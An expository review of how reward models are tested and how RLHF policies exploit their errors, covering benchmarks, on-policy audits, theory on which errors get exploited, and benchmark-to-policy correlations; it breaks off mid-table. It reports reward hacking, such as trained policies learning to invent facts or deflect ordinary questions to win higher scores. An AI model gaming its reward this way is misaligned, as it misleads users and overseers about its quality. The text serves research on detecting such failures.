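# Benchmark Pairs and a Policy's Own Outputs in Diagnosing Reward Model Failures

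## How reward models are tested and how they are used

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response or how likely it is to be correct. Developers use these numbers to improve language models at tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, because people cannot read each of the hundreds of thousands of responses that a single training run produces. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. When the reward model is trained on human choices between responses, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

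Reward models make mistakes. If a reward model gives high scores to a policy's responses that are not good, training makes those responses more common, and the score rises while quality stalls or falls. To find such mistakes beforehand, researchers test reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with responses of known quality. Most of those responses come from models other than the policy being trained. How much a developer can learn about a particular policy from a benchmark error depends on how the reward model's training, testing and later use relate to one another.

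### Learning a score from pairs

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one of them marked as better. Nobody supplies a score. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert describes the usual construction: developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final hidden state into a single number, $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison connects these numbers to the recorded choices:

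$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. *OR Else* (2026) explains that this loss equals $\log 2$, about 0.693, when both responses get the same score, and approaches zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding ten to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 4.5 has no meaning by itself. For this reason, the deep learning textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measure.

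*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a public reward model scored three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A false copy, with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", scored 4.47. A longer version of the false answer, with an added remark on the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Under the formula, the correct answer has a probability of just over 50% of being preferred to its false copy (a gap of 0.01) and 45.5% of being preferred to the longer false answer (a gap of −0.18).

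Ranking accuracy, the usual test result, is the share of test items on which the better response gets the highest score. It ignores the size of the gaps. The correct explanation of the cat beats its false copy by a hundredth of a point, and that counts as a full success. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy on pairs for a given prompt as

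$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,D}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))=\mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big],$$

where $r_G$ is the ground truth reward, the quality that the reward model is meant to capture, and $D$ is a distribution over pairs of responses. The $D$ is easy to overlook. A reward model has no accuracy as such, only an accuracy on some supply of responses, and the same holds one step earlier, in training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a proof that when people's preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting reward model itself depends on which policy's responses they compared.

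### How RewardBench 2 is built

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased requests from real users of chat systems. The responses come from 20 language models or from human writers. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the right answer highest. Random guessing therefore scores 25% in these domains, compared with 50% on benchmarks that use pairs.

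| Domain | Prompts | Source of the wrong answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary errors, plus errors that a system prompt requested | Two language models must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Ordinary failures to obey a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Checking programs, then people |
| Math | 183 | Ordinary wrong solutions | Majority vote among sampled answers, then people |
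| Safety | 450 | Compliance with harmful requests, in some cases after a system prompt had broken the model's refusal | Rubrics, then people |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered version of the prompt | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Answers prepared by hand with help from AI models | People |

Prompts in the Ties domain, by contrast, have many right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). A reward model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

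For the factuality items, Malik and colleagues used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's request) that told the model to include subtle errors in its answer. They also tested versions of the domain with only one kind of wrong answer, and reward models were least accurate on naturally occurring errors. Measured accuracy therefore depends on how the wrong answers were produced, even when the subject and prompts stay the same. The researchers kept a mixture of wrong answers because natural errors alone would have left too few items.

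Their pool of models ranges from Llama 2 7B Chat and an intentionally unsafe variant of Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose a broad pool partly because reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on, so a narrow pool would have favored some reward models over others. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues instead took nearly all the responses from GPT-4o, including those with planted errors, and included each in three styles, so that a reward model cannot pass by favoring the stronger model's writing. Both designs give a fair comparison between reward models, but neither makes the test responses resemble what another model will produce.

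### What the reward model scores in use

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. For each prompt, the developer draws $n$ responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, so every response scored comes from the initial policy, and the prompts are those that arrive at the time of use. As $n$ grows, the kept response lies further out in the upper tail of the scores, and the developer is more likely to keep a rare response that the reward model overrates.

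Researchers quantify how far this selection moves the output distribution using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it for best-of-n as $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, which later work treats as an upper bound. For $n=16$ that is about 1.8 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), and for $n=256$ about 4.5. Even at $n=60{,}000$, the largest value they tried, it is only about 10, so best-of-n stays close to the distribution it samples from.

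Policy gradient training changes the policy's weights. It aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi_\theta$ the current policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the initial policy, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from it. In each step the developer samples several responses per prompt from the current policy and has the reward model score them. The update then makes a response more probable if it scored above the average for its prompt and less probable if it scored below. The next step draws from the changed policy. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran 600 such steps with 64 prompts and 8 samples each, which comes to 307,200 scored responses per run.

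If training reached the maximum of this objective, the probability of each response would be its initial probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$ and rescaled so that the total is one. Small reward errors can therefore have large effects. At $\lambda=0.05$, overrating a response by 0.1 multiplies its odds against an equally good, correctly scored response by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) says that developers train reward models on reference data but evaluate them "on regions heavily emphasized by the optimized policy".

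Some developers have moved from a single learned score to generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses one for tasks whose results are hard to verify. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) adds that DeepSeek-V4's policy itself does the judging. Like a model that outputs a single score, a generative reward model has to assess whatever the policy currently produces.

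### Off-policy pairs, on-policy outputs and three questions

A test pair is off-policy, relative to a given policy, if other models wrote its responses. A response is on-policy if it was sampled from that policy at a stated point in its training. The pool of RewardBench 2 includes Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so a handful of the benchmark's responses are on-policy for someone who continues training that model and off-policy for everyone else. The stated point matters because policies change during training. In one setting studied by Wang and colleagues, responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens over the run, so a sample from the start would be little help in judging how the reward model performs at the end.

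Malik and colleagues use "on-policy" in another sense, for a reward model that shares the policy's lineage, meaning the base model and training stages from which both were built. Their definition doesn't specify which responses the reward model scores.

Razin and colleagues point out that RLHF applies the reward model only to training prompts and on-policy outputs, whereas existing benchmarks are off-policy, so benchmark accuracy may be misleading. (They also show that the spread of scores across the policy's outputs, which accuracy doesn't measure, affects the speed of training.) Whether the reward model errs on benchmark pairs is therefore a separate question from whether it errs on what the policy now writes. The accuracy formula applies to both, with a different $D$ for each. Accuracy can't show whether optimization drives the policy into an error, because that concerns a change in the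 policy.

Suppose the reward model overrates a set $E$ of responses to a prompt. The policy meets this error if it already produces responses in $E$ often enough for them to appear in samples. It exploits the error if training against the reward model makes responses in $E$ more probable. An increase in their probability does not by itself prove exploitation, since reinforcement learning can change a model for other reasons. Agnihotri and Kapoor controlled for this in their experiment on mathematics problems by including a run with coin-flip rewards.

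Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Both reward models were trained on the same preference data and had the same accuracy, 79.8%, on held-out pairs. The researchers tested the policies on two sets of 300 questions before and after training. In one set, the user suggested a wrong answer. Both reward models scored responses that went along with the suggestion about as high as responses that did not, although the ground truth score for going along was clearly lower. This error affected the policies' rewards from the beginning of training, yet their tendency to follow a wrong suggestion hardly changed.

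The other set contained questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. On the initial policies' outputs, the Qwen-based reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above admissions of ignorance. After training against it, the policies invented details in 97% and 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95%. Policies trained against the Llama-based reward model did so in only 17% and 30% of cases. They had learned to deflect instead, and left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

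Training compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward model that scores responses the same with or without a fault does not push the policy in either direction, while one that scores the fault higher pushes the policy toward it at every step. An accuracy figure counts both as errors. The rise from 95% to 100% is small because it started near the maximum, so the contrast between the two reward models is better evidence. Few training prompts gave an opportunity for either behavior, so a lack of opportunity does not by itself explain why only one of them changed. All the policies had under two billion parameters, and a larger policy might learn other errors.

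### A second reward model in place of people

All three questions require knowing which responses are really better, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues needed ground truth at many points along many training runs, with differences small enough to require large numbers of labels at each point, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs with this "gold" model, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and then used the gold model to grade the policies trained against the proxies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues built ten reward models and used one as ground truth for the others. This approach provides inexpensive ground truth for any response, including those that appear only late in training.

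Using a gold model also limits what an experiment can find. If the gold model shares an error with the proxy, the experiment misses it, however much the policy exploits it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other. The risk is greater when the gold and proxy models have a common origin, as in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), where the gold judge, the proxies and the policies all come from the Qwen3 family. An experiment can also count a correct proxy judgment as an error when the gold model is wrong.

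Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agrees with 79% of held-out labels on a set of human-written stories, but they acknowledge that this does not establish its reliability on what the policies write later. The judge has passed an off-policy test, and the study was meant to find out whether such tests are sufficient.

Wang and colleagues took more precautions than most. They averaged two gold models with different base models and had judges from another family, Gemma, check the result on 444 pairs. The judges agreed with the gold score on about 86% of them. The two gold models correlate at 0.925, but both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so part of that agreement may come from a shared training recipe. Since the judges disagreed with the gold score on about one pair in seven, it is adequate for detecting large effects, such as the jump in unanswered questions, but a weak basis for deciding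 whether any single response was overrated.

When a problem has an exact answer, researchers can check a reward model against an answer key instead of relying on a second model's judgment. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company that built the reward model in their study, tuned it on 1,024 labeled solutions written by other models and then froze it. They compared its estimates with the answer key on the solutions their policy produced during training. The estimates were fairly accurate across the full set of training problems. On problems that the initial policy mostly failed, the reward model estimated an average 28% chance that the policy's solutions were correct, but only 17% were. An answer key checks only the final answer, however, and open-ended requests don't have one, so most of the evidence on reward model errors relies on a second model's judgment. *Enhancing Large Language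 Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends that researchers at least test a trained policy on measures independent of the reward model that trained it.

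## What theory says about which errors a policy will exploit

Suppose a reward model scores answers with invented facts 3, good answers 2 and mediocre answers 1. The scores for good and mediocre answers are correct, but answers with invented facts should score 0. One developer's policy, A, fabricates in 5% of its samples, and another developer's policy, B, fabricates in 0.01%. A benchmark that pairs a fabricated answer with a good one reveals the error, and both developers get the same result because neither policy wrote the answers.

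In best-of-$n$, the developer keeps a fabrication whenever the $n$ samples include at least one, since nothing else scores as high. For a fabrication rate $p$, this happens with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Best-of-16 therefore selects a fabrication 56% of the time for A and 0.16% of the time for B. For B, the probability rises to only 2.5% with best-of-256, but it would reach 99.8% at Gao and colleagues' maximum of $n=60{,}000$.

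Ranking accuracy also differs between the two policies if the test pairs come from the policies themselves. The reward model correctly gives equal scores to two answers of the same kind, but it misranks a pair when exactly one answer is a fabrication. This happens in 9.5% of random pairs from A and 0.02% of random pairs from B, so the reward model is 90.5% accurate for A and 99.98% accurate for B. These figures apply before training. Training changes the fabrication rate, and the theoretical work concerns how fast it changes and where it ends up.

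### How training moves a single output

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a deliberately simple policy. It answers one prompt and chooses from a finite set of outputs. Each output $y$ has a fixed list of numbers describing it, the feature vector $\phi(y)$, and the policy has one adjustable vector $\theta$. The inner product of the two is the output's logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

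$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{\exp(\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle)}{\sum_{z}\exp(\langle\phi(z),\theta\rangle)}.$$

Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward score, $V_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_P(y)]$, in infinitely small steps. Time in this model corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. Their Proposition 1 gives the speed at which each logit changes:

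$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta_t\rangle=\pi_{\theta_t}(y)\,a_t(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi_{\theta_t}(z)\,a_t(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle,$$

where $a_t(y)=r_P(y)-V_P(\theta_t)$ is the output's advantage, the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's current average. The first term is the output's own contribution, and the sum collects the contributions of outputs with similar features.

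An output's own contribution is its advantage multiplied by its probability. Suppose each kind of answer in the fabrication example is a single output with features unrelated to the others (vectors of length 1 at right angles), and both policies give good answers in 30% of samples. Policy A's average score is then 1.4, so fabrications have an advantage of 1.6 and good answers only 0.6. But good answers are six times as common, so their logit rises at a speed of 0.18, compared with 0.08 for fabrications. For policy B the speeds are 0.21 and 0.00017, so the score that most overstates an answer's value has almost no influence on B at the start.

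The result changes when outputs share features. Fabrications and good answers, for example, may both be fluent, specific and confident. If their feature vectors have an inner product of 0.5, policy B's good answers add about 0.1 to the rate at which the fabrications' logit rises, which is about 600 times what the fabrications themselves add. The probability of a rare output thus depends much more on the reward model's scores for common outputs that resemble it than on its own score, which is the one a benchmark pair would test.

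Proposition 2 turns the point about rarity into a guarantee. Shang and colleagues compare two training runs from the same start, one using the reward model and one using the ground truth reward $r_G$, where the two rewards differ only on a set of outputs $Z$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error on $Z$ and $R$ the length of the longest feature vector. If

$$\pi_{\theta_0}(Z)\le\frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\,\exp(10R^2T)},$$

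then up to time $T$ the two policies never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. The proof shows that the probability of $Z$ grows slowly as long as it is low. Because the outputs in $Z$ affect the gradient only in proportion to their probability, the two runs then follow nearly the same path. One might expect this simply because training rarely samples such outputs, but the result holds even with exact gradients, which include every output.

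The guarantee is very cautious. Consider a case that can be worked out exactly, in which one output has an overscore of 1 and all others, none of them individually common, have the same correct score. With unrelated features, the output's probability $p$ obeys

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx p^2(1-p)^2.$$

An output's probability reaches one half after about 25 units of time if it starts at 5%. If it starts at 0.01%, it needs about 10,000 units and stays at or below 1% for 9,900 of them. For the same output and $\epsilon=1\%$, Proposition 2 covers only the first 0.53 units. The bound contains an exponential because it must also hold in worse cases, such as when common, high-scoring outputs raise a rare output's probability along with their own.

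Shang and colleagues list three simplifications: linear softmax policies, exact gradients and a single prompt. In a real language model, the features change during training, and an update learned on one prompt affects the answers to others. Sampling also makes the effect of a rare output irregular. In a run the size of Wang and colleagues', a fabrication rate that stayed at 0.01% would produce only about 31 fabrications, or one every twenty steps. The error would have no effect on most updates, but it would affect a few much more strongly than it affects the exact gradient.

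### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues derive five kinds of reward error from these dynamics. In the table, the best output is the one with the highest ground truth reward. The initial average is the average reward of the initial policy's outputs, measured with the reward model unless stated otherwise.

| Error | Condition | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Very high score for a bad output | The score exceeds that of the best output | Harmful: raising the score can lower true quality |
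| Middling score for a bad output | The score lies between the initial average and that of the best output, and the bad output is initially more probable than the best one | Harmful: the policy can stall at the bad output |
| Wrong score below the initial average | The output is not the best one, and high-scoring outputs do not resemble it too closely | Benign: the output generally gains no probability |
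| Wrong score for an improbable output | The initial policy almost never produces the output | Benign: training ends up almost the same |
| Low score for a mediocre output | The output's true reward lies between the initial true average and the best, and it is initially more probable than the best output | Beneficial: the policy can reach the best output sooner |

Only the condition in the first row depends on the reward model alone. The others also depend on the initial policy's probabilities, its average score or both, so the scores on a benchmark pair are not enough to determine which kind of error it contains. An error can also fit more than one row. A fabrication that outscores every good answer meets the first condition for both A and B, and for B it also meets the condition on improbable outputs. Whether that error does harm depends on how long training lasts.

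Errors that leave an output's score below the initial average are benign because the average score never falls during this kind of training. An output that starts with a negative advantage therefore keeps a negative advantage, and its own contribution always pushes its logit down. Suppose the reward model scored fabrications at 1.2 instead of 3. Their true value is still 0 and they still outscore mediocre answers, so a benchmark pair comparing the two would show an error. But policy A's average would be 1.31, so training would push fabrications down. The exception is when the best output is underrated and scores below the average, because training then pushes down the policy's best answer.

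The error is beneficial only if accurate rewards would trap the policy at a mediocre output. Shang and colleagues illustrate this with a best output worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and the rest worth −1. If the policy produces the mediocre output much more often than the best one, the mediocre output's logit grows faster despite its smaller advantage, and the probability of the best output falls. Eventually the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, so nearly all its samples have the same score, the gradient almost vanishes, and the policy takes a long time to escape. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 removes the trap, and the policy moves straight toward the best output.

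Their theorem shows that the time needed is at least of the order of $\pi_{\theta_0}(y_\star)^{-14/13}$ with the true reward, where $y_\star$ is the best output, and at most of the order of $\pi_{\theta_0}(y_\star)^{-1}$ with the wrong reward. The gap grows without limit as the best output becomes rarer, but slowly, because the exponents are close. Ignoring constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of about two when the best output starts with a probability of 0.01%. The theorem also requires the mediocre output to start with nearly nine tenths of the probability. It proves that beneficial errors exist and explains how they work, but it doesn't indicate how common they are.

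The trap becomes worse when the best and mediocre outputs have features pointing in opposing directions, and the policy may never reach the best output. When their features are very similar, the policy may need the mediocre output's score to find the best output at all, so a low score for the mediocre output can hinder the policy instead of helping it.

The trap can also delay exploitation. If we apply the theorem to the reward model's scores instead of true quality, fabrications become the highest-scoring output and good answers become the middling one. A policy that already gives good answers about nine times in ten will concentrate on them further, and its rare fabrications will become rarer before they become more common. Shang and colleagues exchange the roles in a similar way in their corollary showing that a middling score for a bad output is harmful. The protection is temporary because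 the theorem concerns only how long the policy stays in the trap.

### What a KL penalty permits in the end

The KL-penalized training objective suggests that errors on outputs the policy almost never produces can matter, although Proposition 2 might lead a developer to ignore them. The policy that maximizes this objective, $\pi^*$, is the initial policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient earlier written as $\lambda$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other policy reaches the maximum, and that any policy $\mu$ falls short of it by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

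An overscore of $e$ therefore multiplies an output's odds by $\exp(e/\beta)$, however rare the output was. If $\beta=0.1$, the output's starting probability is 0.01% and scores are otherwise equal, an overscore of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises the probability to 1.5%. An overscore of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the probability to 69%. Best-of-n would need about 11,600 samples per prompt to select the output that often. With the original scores of 3, 2 and 1, and good answers in 30% of policy B's initial outputs, fabrications would make up 88% of the outputs at the maximum.

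The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Pangpang Liu, Chengchun Shi and Will Wei Sun, rearranges the formula to express a reward in terms of the change in probability it produces. The same rearrangement shows that an output with starting probability $p$ needs an overscore of $\beta\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ to reach a probability of one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the required overscore is 0.29 for a starting probability of 5% and 0.92 for 0.01%, so an output 500 times rarer needs only 0.63 more.

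The penalty is still substantial. In the case that ends at 69%, the expected score rises by 0.69, but the penalty for a divergence of 5.7 nats offsets 0.57 of that, leaving a net gain of 0.12. By the formula in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, the untrained policy is only 0.12 short of the maximum, although more than two thirds of the outputs at that maximum are bad. A small remaining gain in the objective can therefore come with a very large change in what the policy writes.

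The scale of the scores also matters. If a developer doubles every score and leaves $\beta$ unchanged, an overscore of 0.5 becomes 1, and the bad output's final share rises from 1.5% to 69%. Ranking accuracy stays the same on every benchmark and on every sample from the policy, because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

The two results are consistent because they concern different amounts of training. Proposition 2 fixes a training time and gives a probability below which errors on $Z$ make little difference in that time. Longer training lowers that probability. During training, the gradient multiplies an output's advantage by its probability, which is why the output at 0.01% needed 10,000 units of time in the exact calculation and the one at 5% needed 25. The KL formula leaves out this delay because it describes the policy after training has reached the maximum, however long that takes.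 With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty would slow the rise of the 0.01% output and stop it at 69%.

In this simple case, an overrated output comes to make up more than half of the policy's outputs if its overscore exceeds $\beta\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ and training lasts at least on the order of $\frac{1}{e\,p}$ units of time. Policy B can meet the first condition without ever being trained long enough to meet the second. The calculation also gives little reason to rely on an early check of the policy's outputs. A developer who reads 1,000 responses from a policy with a fabrication rate of 0.01% will find no fabrication nine times out of ten. In the exact calculation, the rate stays at or below 1% for about 99% of the time it takes to reach 50%.

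*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method, using equations for the total probability of bad outputs when an automatic checker makes mistakes. Without a KL penalty, a checker whose mistakes favor bad outputs on balance leads the policy to produce only bad outputs. Any positive penalty leads instead to a stable mixture of good and bad outputs, but the share of bad outputs can come arbitrarily close to 100% as the penalty shrinks.

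### Why a reward model can suit one policy and not another

A reward model can also fail a policy without overrating anything. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the policy's own outputs all get similar scores. They measure the spread by the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

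which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent samples. In the fabrication example, fabrications account for 38% of the variance for policy A and 0.14% for policy B. Almost everything that training can teach B at the start comes from the difference between its good and mediocre answers, where the reward model is right.

Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average of some reward has risen by $\gamma$. The full theorem is

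$$t_\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\min\{1-\exp(-\gamma/9),\,1-\exp(-7/(3\beta))\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $L$ is the maximum response length, $S$ the set of training prompts and $J$ the greatest sensitivity of the model's logits to its parameters during that time. Unlike the results of Shang and colleagues, it applies to any language model that writes one token after another. The proof builds on an earlier finding that the gradient shrinks with the variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training begins, so Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, which rules that out.

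The theorem applies to the average of any function with values between −1 and 1, even if that function is not the reward used in training. One such function equals 1 for a fabrication and 0 for everything else, so its average is the rate of fabrication. The theorem therefore limits exploitation in the same way as improvement. If the reward model barely distinguishes among the responses that a policy produces, the rate of fabrication cannot jump soon after training starts.

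The bound is useless as a forecast of training time. For responses of up to 500 tokens, a sensitivity of 1, a variance of 0.01 and no KL penalty, it guarantees only that a gain of 0.1 takes more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ time units. It also depends only weakly on variance, since cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the bound only tenfold. The theorem indicates the direction of the effect, but the practical case for reward variance rests on the accompanying experiments, in which variance correlated strongly with the speed of improvement.

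The variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward model, so a ranking of reward models for one policy need not hold for another. Razin and colleagues prove this with an example in which two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are both very good. One reward model gives a high score to $y_1$ and the same low score to everything else. The other does the same for $y_2$. Two initial policies have equal average quality, but the first often produces $y_1$ and almost never $y_2$, and the second does the reverse. With the first reward model, the first policy's outputs receive clearly different scores, and it improves within a fixed time. The second policy's outputs receive almost identical scores, and it can take arbitrarily long to improve. With the second reward model, the outcomes are reversed.

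No benchmark that gives each reward model a single score could show this, since both reward models in the construction are right about the one output they score highly and equally uninformative about the rest. This proof and the next one use tabular policies, in which each output has its own logit. The construction isolates the effect, but real policies share parameters among outputs, and two public reward models will rarely differ so much.

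A further theorem shows that a reward model's ranking accuracy does not determine how fast training on it raises true quality. For any initial policy, some reward model ranks every pair correctly but raises true quality arbitrarily slowly when used for training, because it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Another ranks almost every pair wrongly but leads to fast improvement, because it scores one very good output far above the rest. The detailed version of the theorem allows almost any two accuracy levels and any distribution of test pairs, including pairs drawn from the policy itself. An on-policy audit that reports only ranking accuracy therefore misses this difference, as a benchmark does, and needs to examine the scores as well as their order.

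Razin and colleagues describe early training, when a less accurate reward model can produce better results because it moves the policy faster. They don't conclude that accuracy is unimportant. In longer training, ranking errors have more time to take effect, and more accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit. In best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters, a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for any policy and any number of samples.

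Variance measured on the initial policy can also favor the reward that trains the policy more slowly. In the trap described by Shang and colleagues, the true reward starts with a higher variance than the reward that wrongly marks down the mediocre output, but it trains the policy more slowly. Its variance collapses later, once the policy produces the mediocre output nearly every time.

### When a low average error is enough

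Another way to judge a reward model is by its average error, the expected difference between its score and the ground truth on some distribution of responses. Unlike ranking accuracy, average error accounts for the size of each mistake. Developers care about regret, which is how far the true quality of the policy trained against the reward model falls short of the best achievable. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low average error ensures low regret. They also prove that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret.

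The fabrication example shows how both can be true. If the test responses come from policy B, the reward model is wrong by 3 on 0.01% of them and correct on the rest, so its average error is only 0.0003. A policy that maximizes the score with no KL penalty produces only fabrications and has a true quality of 0, while the best policy achieves 2. If fabrications were ten times rarer in the test data, the average error would fall to 0.00003, but the regret would still be 2.

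The positive result follows from a short argument. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model, $\hat\pi$ for the policy that maximizes it, and $\pi_G$ for the truly best policy. Because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high as $\pi_G$ under $\hat r$, its regret is at most the average error of $\hat r$ on the outputs of $\pi_G$ plus the average error on the outputs of $\hat\pi$. Each of these is at most the average error on the test distribution $D$ divided by the smallest probability that $D$ gives to any output. This yields

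$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \frac{2}{\min_y D(y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[|\hat r(y)-r_G(y)|\big].$$

In the example, the smallest probability is 0.0001, so guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000005, which is demanding but conceivable. For real language models, the required error is too small to measure, so the bound is of no use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and at least one of them must have a probability of no more than $10^{-470}$.

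A KL penalty removes some of the danger, since the policy can no longer move all of its probability to a rare output without penalty. But Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches persist with this kind of regularization. For example, an error of 1 on the output that rises from 0.01% to 69% at $\beta=0.1$ adds only 0.0001 to the average error on the initial policy's responses.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset, handle the problem by replacing the smallest probability in the bound with coverage coefficients, which measure how much more often an action occurs under a policy than in the data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares two ways of using a learned reward. A greedy policy takes whatever the reward model scores highest, and its guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy that the class of reward models could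 favor. A pessimistic method, which lowers the scores of responses whose value the data leave uncertain, needs good coverage only of the best policy. However, the developer must know which policy produced the data and set an upper limit in advance on how far the best available reward model is from the truth. The worst-case value for that limit may be too crude to help.

Coverage creates a circular problem for a developer choosing test responses. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes it for learned simulators, models that predict what an environment will do next and that a policy can exploit much as it exploits a reward model. A good guarantee requires data that already cover the policies that might exploit the simulator's errors, but those policies don't exist until they are trained against the simulator. The paper proposes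 training a policy whose reward is the simulator's prediction error and collecting new data where that policy goes. It proves that finding the worst-case policy for the simulator is equivalent to this training problem. Applying the method to reward models would require a ground truth score for every response the error-seeking policy produces, including responses unlike any that people have labeled before.

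## How well benchmark scores predict trained policies

The theoretical guarantees require error rates too small to measure, so developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. To test how well this works, researchers score several reward models on a benchmark, use each one to train the same initial policy or filter its outputs, and check whether higher scores go with better results. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the results rise with the benchmark scores along a straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and negative if higher scores tend to go with worse results. Most of these studies use best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of policy gradient training that limits the size of each update.

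### Three studies from 2024

Three studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models used in them, but they raised the doubts that later work investigated.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) built four reward models, two at each of two sizes. At each size, they trained one model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-labeled comparisons, and the other on a larger mixture of datasets. They scored all four on the original RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, and used each with the same initial policy, Tulu 2 13B.

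| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | PPO, all tests | PPO, school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
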